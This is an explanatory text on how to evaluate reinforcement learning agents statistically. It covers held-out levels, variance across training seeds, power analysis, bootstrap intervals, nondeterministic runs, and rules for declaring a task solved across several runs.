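Kirk and colleagues use an example with friction and gravity to show how far a test can depart from training. Suppose an agent trains on levels where friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and on levels where gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. A new level with friction 0.7 and gravity 1 is within the training range. A level with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has seen only separately. A level with friction 0.2 is outside the range, and they see no reason to expect a standard agent to cope with it.

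Generators that accept only a seed, such as Procgen's, don't allow this kind of test, and researchers can choose only how many seeds to train on. Kirk and colleagues consider testing on held-out seeds, after training on all the others, a very weak check of generalisation. They still want it to become standard throughout reinforcement learning, because the older habit of testing on the training levels is worse.

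Hand-designed levels are one way to get a new kind of test. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) compares methods for generating training levels, and tests the agents on hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. On one level, agents from two of the methods had a solve rate of 1.00 and agents from another had 0.00. On a harder level, agents from all four methods had 0.00. An average over such levels hides these large differences, and success on one level is weak evidence of success on the next.

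The 98% on new CoinRun levels doesn't show what the agent would do if somebody moved the coin. The maze agent's score with red balls has the same limit.

### One run or many, training levels or unseen levels

An experimenter can test one run or many, on training levels or on unseen ones. Published work contains examples of all four combinations.

Go-Explore, a method that excelled at the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, succeeded on the same level it was trained on. Küttler and colleagues point out that it memorises sequences of actions that lead back to places it has already reached, which works because the game always responds in the same way. A single run of this kind proves that a high score is attainable in that game, but it is no evidence of how well the method would do in a changed version.

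*MazeBase* (2015), which presents a collection of small grid games, reports only the best of ten training runs for each type of model, judged by average reward. Some of the models could play certain games on larger maps than they had trained on, so their success was not limited to familiar levels. But for all except the simplest model, performance varied significantly across the ten runs, so reporting only the best one biased the published scores upward.

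*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) compares methods on Procgen using ten training seeds each, and scores every run on the same 200 levels it trained on. This is a sensible way to compare how reliably the methods master a given set of levels, but it doesn't show whether any of the policies would work on unseen levels.

Five runs of CoinRun's deeper network, each trained on 16,000 levels, averaged 97.8% on new levels, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

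| | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| **One run** | This policy can solve these levels. It may have memorised them, and other runs may fail. Case: Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge. | This policy can handle new levels like those in the test. Other runs may fail. Case: the best of ten instances in *MazeBase*. |
| **Many runs** | The procedure reliably yields policies that solve these levels. All of them may have memorised the levels. Case: ten runs on 200 fixed Procgen levels in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*. | The procedure reliably yields policies that can handle new levels like those in the test. Case: five CoinRun runs with 16,000 training levels. |

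Neither test can replace the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the runs of some procedure learn to search for the goal, and solve 99% of the training levels and 98% of new ones. The other half memorise, and solve 99% of the training levels but only 67% of new ones. Every run scores about 99% on the training levels, so adding more runs doesn't reveal the difference. Testing a single run on 10,000 new levels gives either 98% or 67%, accurate to within a percentage point, but doesn't show that the other figure was equally likely. To discover the split, the researcher has to train several times and test each policy on new levels.

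The CoinRun results show a milder version of this. With 1,000 training levels, the deeper network solved 84.8% of new levels on average. Testing each policy over 10,000 episodes gives its score a standard error of only about 0.4 points, but the standard deviation across the five training runs was 2.2 points. More test episodes would reduce the standard error but not the differences between runs.

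The spread can be much larger with small training sets and short runs. In a pilot with three training seeds, Reveron-Fonseca compared maze agents with and without memory. On unseen mazes, the agent with memory led by 17 points under one seed and by 42 under another. Some of that difference may be evaluation noise, but a researcher who used only one training seed could have reported either figure.

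Repeated training runs can also use either the same training levels or a new set each time. Cobbe and colleagues drew a new set for each of the five runs in their main experiment, so the 2.2 points may reflect differences between sets of levels as well as between training seeds. In later comparisons they gave every run the same 500 levels, which rules out differences between sets but makes the result specific to those levels.

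## How many runs, levels and evaluations does a claim need?

The number of runs, levels and evaluations a claim needs depends on what makes the scores vary. If most of the variation comes from differences between the trained policies, a researcher needs more training runs. More test episodes, which take much less compute, will help if most of it comes from luck during testing. A researcher can measure each source of variation separately using generalisability theory, a branch of statistics long used for exam marks and ratings, and then plan the experiment around the largest sources.

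### Where the variation in a score comes from

Reveron-Fonseca applied the theory to the small maze agents. The model splits the score of a single test episode, Y(s, m, e), into five parts:

$$Y(s, m, e) = \mu + a_s + b_m + c_{sm} + \varepsilon_{sme}$$

Here μ is the average over all policies, mazes and attempts. The seed effect a<sub>s</sub> is the amount by which the policy from training seed s beats that average. The level effect b<sub>m</sub> is the amount by which maze m is easier than average for every policy. The seed-by-level effect c<sub>sm</sub> covers mazes that suit one policy better than they suit the others. The remainder, ε<sub>sme</sub>, is evaluation noise, which changes when the same policy tries the same maze again.

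Suppose the average success rate is 59%. One policy is 6 points better than average, one maze is 20 points easier than average, and the policy does 5 points worse in that maze than you would expect from those two differences. Its chance of success there is 59 + 6 + 20 − 5 = 80%, and whether any one attempt succeeds depends on evaluation noise.

The theory treats the effects as independent random draws with a mean of zero, and measures each one's size by its variance. Estimating the variances requires a crossed design, in which every policy attempts every maze.

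Reveron-Fonseca trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with the same 30 training seeds. The LSTM carries information from step to step, while the MLP responds only to the current view. Reveron-Fonseca then ran each of the 60 final policies three more times on each of the 64 test mazes, for 5,760 episodes per type of network.

The three attempts share a policy and a maze, so any disagreement among them is evaluation noise. The seed variance takes more work, because the policies' average scores would differ somewhat even if all the policies were equally good. With M mazes and R attempts at each, the estimate is

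$$\hat{\sigma}^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{MS_{\text{seed}} - MS_{\text{seed} \times \text{level}}}{M R}$$

where MS<sub>seed</sub> is the observed variance of the policies' average scores multiplied by MR, and MS<sub>seed×level</sub> is the value it would be expected to take if there were no seed effect. The subtraction can give a negative number, which Reveron-Fonseca reports as zero.

These are the results for the MLP.

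| Source of variation | Variance per episode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | 0.0032 | 1% |
| Level | 0.0911 | 37% |
| Seed by level | 0.0184 | 8% |
| Evaluation noise | 0.1313 | 54% |

The four components add up to 0.244, which is close to the variance calculated directly from the success rate. The MLP succeeded in 58.7% of these episodes, and a yes-or-no outcome with that success rate has a variance of 0.587 × 0.413, or 0.242.

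The training seed accounts for about 1% of the variation between single episodes, but for much more of the variation between runs' scores. Averaging over 64 mazes divides the noise variance and the seed-by-level variance by 64, to 0.0021 and 0.0003, but leaves the seed variance at 0.0032 because the same policy plays every maze. Evaluation noise then makes up 37% of the variance between run scores for the MLP and 16% for the LSTM.

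Most of the difference between two runs was therefore real, but a single test still ranked the policies imperfectly. When the same policies took the test twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 for the LSTM and 0.70 for the MLP. The average over all 30 policies barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.9% for the LSTM and from 58.9% to 58.7% for the MLP.

### What an extra run, level or evaluation buys

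Once the variances are known, a researcher can work out the precision of an experiment that nobody has run yet. With n<sub>s</sub> training runs, n<sub>m</sub> levels and n<sub>r</sub> evaluations of each policy on each level, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{level}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r} + \left[ \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{level}}}{n_m} \right]$$

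The term in brackets applies only if the claim is about new levels from the same generator. For a claim about these particular levels, their difficulty is part of what the experiment measures, so it adds no uncertainty.

Adding training runs shrinks every term except the one in brackets, adding levels shrinks every term except the first, and adding evaluations on the same levels shrinks only the noise term.

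For ten MLP runs, each tested once on the same 64 mazes, the first three terms are 0.00032, 0.00003 and 0.00021, which add up to about 0.00055. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.0235 or 2.35 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 4.6 points, either side of the average. For a claim about new mazes, the bracketed term adds 0.0911/64, or 0.00142, and the interval widens to 8.7 points either side.

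The same calculation gives the margins for other designs.

| Runs | Mazes | Attempts per maze | Test episodes | Margin for these mazes | Margin for new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 1 | 192 | ±8.4 | ±11.2 |
| 10 | 64 | 1 | 640 | ±4.6 | ±8.7 |
| 20 | 64 | 1 | 1,280 | ±3.3 | ±8.1 |
| 10 | 64 | 3 | 1,920 | ±4.0 | ±8.4 |
| 10 | 192 | 1 | 1,920 | ±3.9 | ±5.8 |
| 10 | 321 | 1 | 3,210 | ±3.8 | ±5.0 |

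Doubling the number of runs from ten to twenty makes a claim about these mazes more precise but does little for a claim about new ones. Even with unlimited training runs, testing on 64 mazes would leave a margin of error of 7.4 points for new mazes, and reducing it to 5 points would take at least 140 mazes.

The fourth and fifth designs use the same number of test episodes, but one attempt at each of 192 mazes is better than three attempts at each of 64, because a new maze resamples the level as well as the evaluation noise. If a generator can easily produce new levels, the main reason to repeat a level is to measure evaluation noise, which can't be separated from the seed-by-level effect when each policy plays each maze once.

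These margins are approximate. The 95% interval for the seed variance runs from 0.0012 to 0.0053, so the number of runs needed for a margin of 5 points on the fixed mazes, given as nine, could be anywhere from six to twelve. The multiplier 1.96 is also correct only if the variances are known. A researcher who estimates the spread from the same three runs has to use 4.30 instead, which widens the margin from ±8.4 to ±18.5.

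### Detecting a gap between two procedures

Researchers more often want to know whether one training procedure is better than another. A power analysis works out in advance how many runs that comparison needs, and *How Many Random Seeds?* is a tutorial on the method for reinforcement learning. The researcher chooses the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, the acceptable rate of false alarms, usually 5%, and the power, which is the probability of detecting a true gap of size δ and is usually 80%. If each run of one procedure is paired with a run of the other, and the difference within a pair has variance V, the number of pairs is

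$$n_s = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. The gap is squared, so a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

In the 30 pairs of maze agents, the LSTM led by 25.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from 20.8 to 29.5. It was ahead under 29 seeds and level under the other. That gap would be statistically significant under any reasonable test, but finding out what the LSTM's advantage consists of takes a different kind of experiment. Reveron-Fonseca then calculated how many pairs would be needed to detect smaller gaps on the same 64 mazes.

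| True gap in final success | Pairs needed, one evaluation | Pairs needed, three evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 3 |
| 10 points | 11 | 9 |
| 5 points | 43 | 36 |

Repeating the evaluation saves few training runs, because evaluation noise makes up only a quarter of the variance of the gap, but it adds little time. Training took five or six minutes per run on a laptop, while three replays of all 22 saved checkpoints took about one minute, so replaying only the final policy would take seconds.

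The first row gives too few pairs because the formula treats V as known. The published counts imply that V is about 0.0135, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.6 points. With that much variation, a standard t-test on three pairs would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points, and would need five pairs to reach 80%. The other rows also need about two extra pairs, which matters little when the total is 43. Tests that make fewer assumptions need even more pairs. One such test flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25, and significance at the 5% level takes at least six pairs.

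A bigger weakness of power analysis is that V usually comes from a small pilot. If the scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation is estimated from five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it could be anywhere from about a third of the calculated number to eight times that number. If the pilot runs all happen to agree, the calculation will give far too few runs.

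Pairing runs by training seed seems not to have reduced the variance of the gap between the two networks' scores. Pairing helps when a seed that is lucky for one network is also lucky for the other, because the shared luck cancels in the gap. Here the variance of the gap is about equal to the sum of the two networks' variances, as expected if the runs were unrelated. Seed 7, for example, gives both networks the same sequence of training mazes, but they start with different weights and soon take different actions. Testing both networks on the same mazes is far more useful, because the mazes' average difficulty cancels out.

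The choice of mazes can be ignored as a source of uncertainty only if the claim is about those 64 mazes. Some mazes favour the LSTM more than others, so the average gap would change on a new set. Estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 pairs of runs for the fixed 64 mazes and 178 for new mazes. Working backwards from these figures, the choice of 64 mazes contributes about 4.7 points of uncertainty, which leaves almost no room for other sources. With 128 mazes, fewer than 40 pairs would be enough for a claim about new mazes.

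The number of runs needed depends on the choice of score too. Reveron-Fonseca also measured the area under the learning curve, in effect the average success rate over all of training, and found that nine pairs were enough to detect a 5-point gap in it, against 43 for final success. But the two networks differed by 25.1 points in final success and by only 5.8 in area, since both did badly early on. By the same formula, detecting these actual differences would take fewer pairs with final success (two) than with area (six or seven). A yes-or-no verdict on whether each run learned the task needs many more runs than either score, because evaluation noise affects it much more.

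These counts come from one task, one algorithm and two very small networks. The method also applies to other experiments, but each needs its own variance estimates.

### Intervals from a handful of runs

For larger agents, the best evidence on how quickly estimates settle as runs are added comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). CRAX is a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping a separate measure, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. It runs fast enough on a graphics processor that the team could train eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for 500 million steps per run. They then calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval for the final score would have been with fewer runs.

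Averaged over tasks, the interval extended about 90% of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. A score of 100 from three runs would typically have a range of 60 to 140. With three seeds, the intervals for different algorithms overlapped for most of training, and the ranking of the algorithms was unresolved.

The interval narrows steeply at first for two reasons. The precision of the average grows with the square root of the number of runs, which alone would narrow a 40% interval at three seeds to 31% at five. The rest probably comes from a better estimate of the spread, which reduces the multiplier that a standard t interval applies to the standard error from 12.7 with two runs to 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five. After that the multiplier hardly changes, and each halving of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs. Tomilin and colleagues conclude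 that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks. That may be true of each extra seed, but whether five are enough depends on the size of the gap between the algorithms.

The averages also cover tasks with very different intervals. With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% of the mean on two navigation tasks and about 30% on three others, including one where a six-legged robot has to walk without using some of its legs. On the hardest tasks it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Small means may also inflate some of the large percentages, since the figures combine rewards with costs, and a safe agent's cost can be close to zero.

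Using too few runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have known from those three runs that the next 17 would disagree.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) covers how to compare algorithms on a suite of tasks with only a few runs per task. It recommends reporting every summary as an interval instead of a single number, computed with a bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws as many runs as were originally made, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the summary from these runs, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

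The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs represent the runs that might have occurred, though it doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. Three runs on one task can produce only ten different resamples, and none of them contains a run worse than the worst one observed. With dozens of tasks, there are far more possible resamples, and the method is much more reliable.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, illustrate the risk of drawing conclusions from a single task. They trained simulated cars with and without an extra reward from a model that compares pictures of the road with descriptions of safe driving. Their main measure was the share of test episodes in which the collision cost exceeded four times the limit. On the easiest of their three settings, with three runs per method, this share rose from 14.0% to 32.7% with the extra reward,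 and the bootstrap interval for the increase ran from 5.3 to 35.3 points. The evidence of harm is weaker than this interval suggests, because an ordinary t interval from the same six runs extends from roughly −16 to +53 points. Tetteh and Fleming also warn that an exact test on so few runs can't reach significance.

Tetteh and Fleming's hardest setting shows why the interval has to be calculated from runs and not from episodes. Ten runs per method, each tested in 50 episodes, showed a fall from 31.6% to 19.4%. They resampled the training runs, which gave an interval of −21.8 to −3.2 points. If they had treated the 500 episodes per method as independent, the interval would have been about −17.5 to −6.9, little more than half as wide. Episodes from the same policy share its strengths and faults, so 500 episodes from ten policies give much less information about the training procedure than 500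 separately trained policies would.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, calculated over the scores of all runs on all tasks together. A single very high score can distort an ordinary mean but not this one. It also varies less than a median from one set of runs to the next, because it uses more of the data. Scores from different tasks must be on a common scale, for instance one where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

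The interquartile mean can discard failures even over a whole suite. Suppose an algorithm fails in all ten runs on one of five tasks. Those ten scores all fall among the lowest 12 of the 50, which the interquartile mean drops, so the summary would be the same whether the agents on that task were slightly bad or disastrous. On a single task with no outlying runs, the interquartile mean and the ordinary mean hardly differ. For the LSTM maze agents, they were 84.9% and 84.0%.

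Patterson and colleagues argue that the scale of modern experiments often conflicts with the need for sound statistical evidence, because large networks, many tasks, the search for good settings and repeated runs must all share the same computing budget.

More seeds don't fix a comparison in which one algorithm had better settings. In CRAX's task of pushing a block to a goal, changing one setting, the limit on how far an update can move the policy, raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. Running twenty seeds at the original settings would have estimated the original ranking more precisely, but that ranking holds only for those settings.

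### One policy can have many scores

The discussion so far has treated evaluation noise as a single variance, but the shape of its distribution can matter as much as its size. *Let's Play Again* trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then evaluated each of the 150 policies over 100 episodes. It left out the randomly repeated actions that other researchers often add to these games.

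In Breakout, where the player knocks down bricks with a ball, the scores for one set of policies covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. The mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, a single game typically differed from the mean by about 100 points. A reader who takes "209.3 ± 3.2" as the spread of individual scores will greatly underestimate how much they vary.

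In Q\*bert, the scores of individual policies trained by one of the algorithms had two peaks. The mean score, 2,425, was one of the least common. The other two algorithms didn't produce this pattern, so it probably wasn't a feature of the game. Scores in Space Invaders also had two peaks, but only when the researchers combined the scores of all the policies.

Anyone using one of the Q\*bert policies should expect both kinds of game from it, whereas someone with a Space Invaders policy from the lower group might get a better one by training again. The pooled histograms look similar, so telling the two cases apart requires plotting each policy's scores separately.

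Another set of ten policies all had similar spreads of scores. With only a few games per policy, some seeds would have looked better than others through luck in testing. Running a hundred games per policy makes that mistake much less likely.

### When the same seed gives a different policy

The variance model labels each run by its training seed, but whether the seed determines the run depends on the software. In the hovering task from *GzDRL*, runs that shared a seed had identical weights at every checkpoint, and all finished with a return of 18.43. Runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, about 7% of the mean.

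Simulated runs can be hard to make exactly repeatable. Robot simulators often run as separate programs that exchange messages with the agent, and message delays can vary with whatever else the computer is doing. *GzDRL* reports 100 runs of the same task from the same starting state in a conventional set-up of this kind. The agent's actions took effect after a varying number of simulation steps, and the robot's paths drifted apart. When the simulator and the agent advanced in lockstep within one program, the paths were effectively identical.

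Tetteh and Fleming report much larger differences. In five pairs of identically configured runs of a racing task, returns within a pair differed by as much as 47%, and in four pairs one run had more than twice the collision cost of the other at some point in training. These are the largest gaps at any stage, so the final policies may have been closer. In their driving simulator, they compared two independently trained groups with the same configuration on the four seeds the groups had in common. The proportion of episodes with very high collision costs differed by 11.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 12.2-point improvement they measured from the extra reward.

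The results on the four shared seeds differed, so the seed did not determine everything about a run. The software may have caused the difference, but so may the random traffic or the hardware. The driving simulator draws the traffic separately from the seed that selects the road, and the training runs kept this random traffic. The runs also used a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor. Different processors can round the same calculation differently, and a tiny difference early in training can grow.

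Randomness of this kind doesn't undermine an estimate of how well a procedure usually does, because each run is still a draw from the procedure's possible outcomes and the variance across seeds includes the extra variation. But rerunning a published seed may not reproduce the published policy, so a team that wants others to check a particular policy has to release its weights. The randomness also removes any benefit of pairing runs by seed.

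A simple check is to train one seed twice and compare the two sets of weights. If the weights match, the repeats count as one run. If they differ, the repeats may be nearly as informative as runs with new seeds, since the scores of Bjorck and colleagues' paired runs were almost uncorrelated.

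## How are results across seeds combined with other criteria into a verdict?

An acquisition verdict is a yes-or-no judgement, under a stated rule, of whether a run has learned its task. The rule must define success for a single run before researchers can count successful runs. They can draw on five kinds of condition, though a given rule might use only two or three.

| Condition | Example | What could pass without it |
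|---|---|---|
| Absolute threshold | at least 75% of episodes succeed | a policy that has improved but still fails most of the time |
| Margin over a random and an untrained policy | at least 20 points better than both | a policy that does no better than chance on an easy task |
| Persistence | two successive tests at the required level | one lucky test, or a brief peak in training |
| Held-out levels | mazes that the agent never trained on | a policy that memorised its training levels |
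| Required share of successful runs | 8 of 10 training seeds | a procedure that worked once by luck |

The first four conditions apply to a single run, and the last applies to the training procedure. The margin uses two baselines because an untrained network doesn't act quite at random. Its initial weights may favour some actions over others. On Reveron-Fonseca's test mazes, random actions succeeded 14.1% of the time, while the untrained networks averaged 11.3% and 12.2%.

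### The "solved" thresholds of OpenAI Gym

Some early rules were little more than a fixed score threshold. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a toolkit that gives many practice tasks a common interface. For some tasks, Gym set an average score at which an agent had "solved" them. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a point for each step, up to 200 in the first version and 500 in the second. *Unentangled quantum reinforcement learning agents in the OpenAI Gym* (2022) lists the required averages over 100 consecutive episodes as 195 and 475 for the two CartPole versions, and 200 for Lunar Lander. Acrobot had no such threshold.

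The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, part of the documentation for Gym's successor Gymnasium, still gives thresholds of 195 for the first version of the task and 475 for the second. But *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning* (2018) puts the threshold for the second version at 450, so an agent that averages 460 would have solved it by the paper's threshold but not by Gymnasium's.

Averaging over 100 episodes protects against one lucky episode, but it can hide failures. An agent that balances the pole for all 500 steps in 95 episodes and drops it almost immediately in the other five still averages about 475. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gives the criterion for Mountain Car as an average of −110, which can hide even more failures. If episodes stop at 200 steps, an agent that escapes the valley in 100 steps in nine out of ten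 episodes and fails to escape in the tenth averages exactly −110.

Gymnasium also offers a version of CartPole in which the agent loses a point when the pole falls and scores 0 otherwise. The threshold for this version is 0, so an agent meets it only if the pole stays up in every episode. The two official thresholds for the same physical task are therefore quite different standards.

Requiring a 100-episode average also doesn't settle when to measure it. If a researcher calculates it during training, the policy changes within those 100 episodes, and every further episode gives the run another chance to pass. *Natural Gradient Deep Q-learning* reports the best 100-episode average of the run. The Gym criteria don't specify a number of runs, so one successful run is enough to meet them.

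Where Gymnasium has no threshold, researchers have set their own. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) uses 1,500 for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker that earns a point for each step it stays up, plus a reward for speed. A walker that stays up for a full episode of 1,000 steps must average 0.5 points per step for speed to reach this threshold. The paper takes such a score to imply stable walking, but a walker that earned 2 points per step for speed and fell after 500 steps would also score 1,500. The paper does advise caution about the threshold because the reward for movement has no upper limit.

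*One-shot World Models Using a Transformer Trained on a Synthetic Prior* (2024) uses a formula instead:

$$R_{\text{solved}} = R_{\text{max}} - 0.03\,(R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{random}})$$

R<sub>max</sub> is an expert's score and R<sub>random</sub> is the expected score of random actions. An agent must get at least 97% of the way from R<sub>random</sub> to R<sub>max</sub>. The 3% shortfall was chosen to match the threshold for the first version of CartPole, where random play lasts roughly 20 steps and the formula gives about 195. For the second version it would give about 486, which is stricter than the official 475. The formula makes thresholds comparable between tasks, but the 3% is a convention.

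### A rule with margins and persistence

Reveron-Fonseca's rule for the maze agents contains four of the five conditions. A run acquires the task when its success rate is no lower than the following level in two validation tests in a row:

$$\max(s_{\text{rand}} + 0.2,\; s_0 + 0.2,\; 0.75)$$

Here s<sub>rand</sub> is the success rate of random actions and s<sub>0</sub> is that of the untrained network. Every 10,000 training steps, the agent was tested with one attempt at each of 32 mazes it never trained on. The rule applies to each run separately, so it doesn't require a particular share of runs to succeed.

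The margins made no difference on this task. Random actions solved 15.6% of the validation mazes, so a run needed only 35.6% to clear that margin, and both networks started near the random success rate. In practice, a run had to solve 24 of the 32 mazes (75%) twice in a row. The margins would matter only if one of the baselines exceeded 55%, and no run could pass if a baseline exceeded 80%, because the required success rate would be over 100%. A margin defined as a share of the remaining distance above the baseline, like the one in *One-shot World Models*, avoids that problem.

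Requiring two consecutive passes gives less protection against luck than it seems to. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 70% in every maze and never improves. It would solve at least 24 of 32 mazes in about 34% of tests, and in both of two given consecutive tests about 12% of the time. But the rule accepts any two consecutive passes. Over ten tests, each with new random draws, the probability of at least one such pair is about 60%. Real mazes differ in difficulty, which makes scores somewhat less variable than in this example, but a longer run still has more chances to pass by luck. The verdict also stands even if the success rate later falls.

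### How noisy the maze verdict was

Under this rule, 26 of the 30 LSTM runs acquired the task and none of the 30 MLP runs did. Reveron-Fonseca then replayed the saved checkpoints, changing only the evaluation seeds, and applied the rule again. The verdict changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdict, against 16% for the LSTM's final success rate. The 95% interval for the variance due to training seeds included zero, so these verdicts gave no clear evidence that some LSTM runs were better than others.

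The verdict is noisy partly because a small change in score can reverse it. A run must solve 24 mazes twice to pass, so one that solves 24 and then 23 misses by a single maze. Many runs also had only a few tests in which to pass, because the successful LSTM runs met the rule at a median of 170,000 steps and training stopped at 200,000. The four that failed may have needed only a little more training. When Reveron-Fonseca trained the same network with 20 new seeds for 300,000 steps, all 20 runs passed, and they averaged 95.0% on a new set of mazes.

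Verdicts are probably least stable for agents whose true success rate is close to the threshold. In the same set of longer runs, a network that received its last four views and the step number averaged 74.2% on the new mazes, and 5 of its 10 runs acquired the task. The small MLP averaged 61.9%, and none of its 10 runs acquired the task.

Because of this noise, comparing procedures by their verdicts takes many runs. Reveron-Fonseca calculates that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 pairs of runs, whereas 11 pairs are enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rate. Evaluating each checkpoint three times instead of once would reduce the 93 to 46. Detecting a 5-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 369 pairs with one evaluation per checkpoint and 183 with three.

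However, those figures compare 10 points on two different scales. The LSTM led the MLP by 25 points in final success but by 87 points in the share of runs that acquired the task, because the threshold happened to lie between the two networks' usual scores. A gap of 87 points is easy to detect with either measure. The verdict is a poor way to tell which of two procedures is better when both usually pass or both usually fail.

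Reveron-Fonseca advises against giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent has learned the task unless the researcher reports many seeds and several evaluations of each checkpoint. The 76% figure applies to this rule and this task, and a different threshold would change it.

### Three conditions at once

Requiring several kinds of evidence together also makes a criterion harder to pass by luck. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work out a hidden rule by trial and error. The agent moves nine objects, one at a time, from a 6×6 board into four buckets. The rule determines which moves the game accepts, and it may depend on an object's colour, shape or position, or on the order of the moves. The agent loses one point for each rejected move, and each episode starts with a new random board.

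Mathew and colleagues trained most agents under five seeds, for up to 10,000 episodes per run, and continued each run until it met three conditions:

- ten accepted moves in a row
- a mean error rate below 25% over ten episodes
- a maximum error rate below 25% over five episodes

They required all three conditions to avoid declaring success too early. The first is weak by itself, because an agent whose moves are right half the time will make ten correct moves in a row after about 2,000 moves on average. Such an agent takes about 18 moves per board, so this is little more than 100 episodes. The other two conditions would exclude it, because its error rate stays near 50%.

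The maximum error rate shows bad episodes that the mean can obscure. An agent can average 20% errors over ten episodes even if it fails badly in two of them. If the error rate is the share of moves the game rejects, three errors on a nine-object board are enough to reach 25%, so the agent has to complete five boards in a row with at most two errors on each. The first condition also covers more than one board, because an episode with nine objects can't include ten accepted moves.

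For each condition, Mathew and colleagues record how long each of the five runs took to meet it and report the median. The median is the third-fastest time, so it would be the same whether the two slowest runs met the condition slightly later or never met it. Using the median to judge whether a procedure works is therefore equivalent to requiring three successes out of five.

The choice of condition also affected which hidden rules appeared hardest in the same runs. For agents that received the board as a grid of features, the ranking by accepted moves in a row often differed from the ranking by mean error rate, mostly among rules of similar kinds. The two rankings agreed better for agents that received a list of objects.

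### All of the runs, most of them, or the average

Once each run has a verdict, the researcher needs a rule for combining them. If each run passes independently with probability q, the probability that at least k of n runs pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which j runs succeed. These are the results for several rules.

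| Passes required | q = 50% | q = 70% | q = 90% | q = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 17% | 59% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 38% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 3% | 35% | 90% |

If the criterion is that every run must succeed, a procedure that succeeds in 90% of its runs passes 59% of the time with five runs and 35% of the time with ten. With enough runs any imperfect procedure will fail, so the criterion penalises researchers for collecting more evidence.

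Requiring a fixed share of seeds to succeed avoids this problem. "Four of five" and "eight of ten" both accept the 90% procedure more than nine times out of ten, but the larger test is better at rejecting weak procedures. A procedure that works half the time passes the larger test in 5% of cases and the smaller one in 19%. The more tolerant rules support weaker claims, though. Eight successes in ten give a 95% lower bound of only 49% for the true share of successful runs, compared with 74% for ten out of ten.

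The probability q reflects luck in testing as well as differences between policies. If every policy from a procedure is competent but each has a 10% chance of failing its test through bad luck, a rule that requires ten passes out of ten would reject the procedure 65% of the time. Requiring every run to pass makes noise in the individual verdicts much more likely to cause a competent procedure to be rejected.

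*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI models write reward functions, train agents with them, and judge from images whether an agent has solved the task. The judge sees only the middle-ranked run for each reward function, so that an unusually good or bad run doesn't decide the outcome. The team then checked all eleven cases where the system had declared success. A case passed if at least 8 of 10 runs, or 4 of 5 in one environment, completed the task in at least half of their last 1,000 training episodes.

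Ten of the eleven cases passed, and 94 of the 105 runs met the 50% threshold. The case that failed had six good runs out of ten, so the judge had seen a successful run while four others fell short. One of the cases that passed had eight runs with completion rates between 85% and 92%, and two between 11% and 12%. The verdict is correct in that most runs succeeded, but a reader who saw only "passed" would not know that one run in five had nearly failed. Triantafyllidis and colleagues also leave open how runs with new seeds would perform.

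Averaging the scores before applying the threshold can change the verdict. Suppose five runs have success rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, and the threshold is 0.75. The procedure passes on the average, which is 0.78. It also passes if at least four of the five runs must reach the threshold, but fails if every run must. If the four good runs had scored 0.76 instead, the average would be 0.63, so the procedure would fail on the average but still pass under the four-of-five rule.

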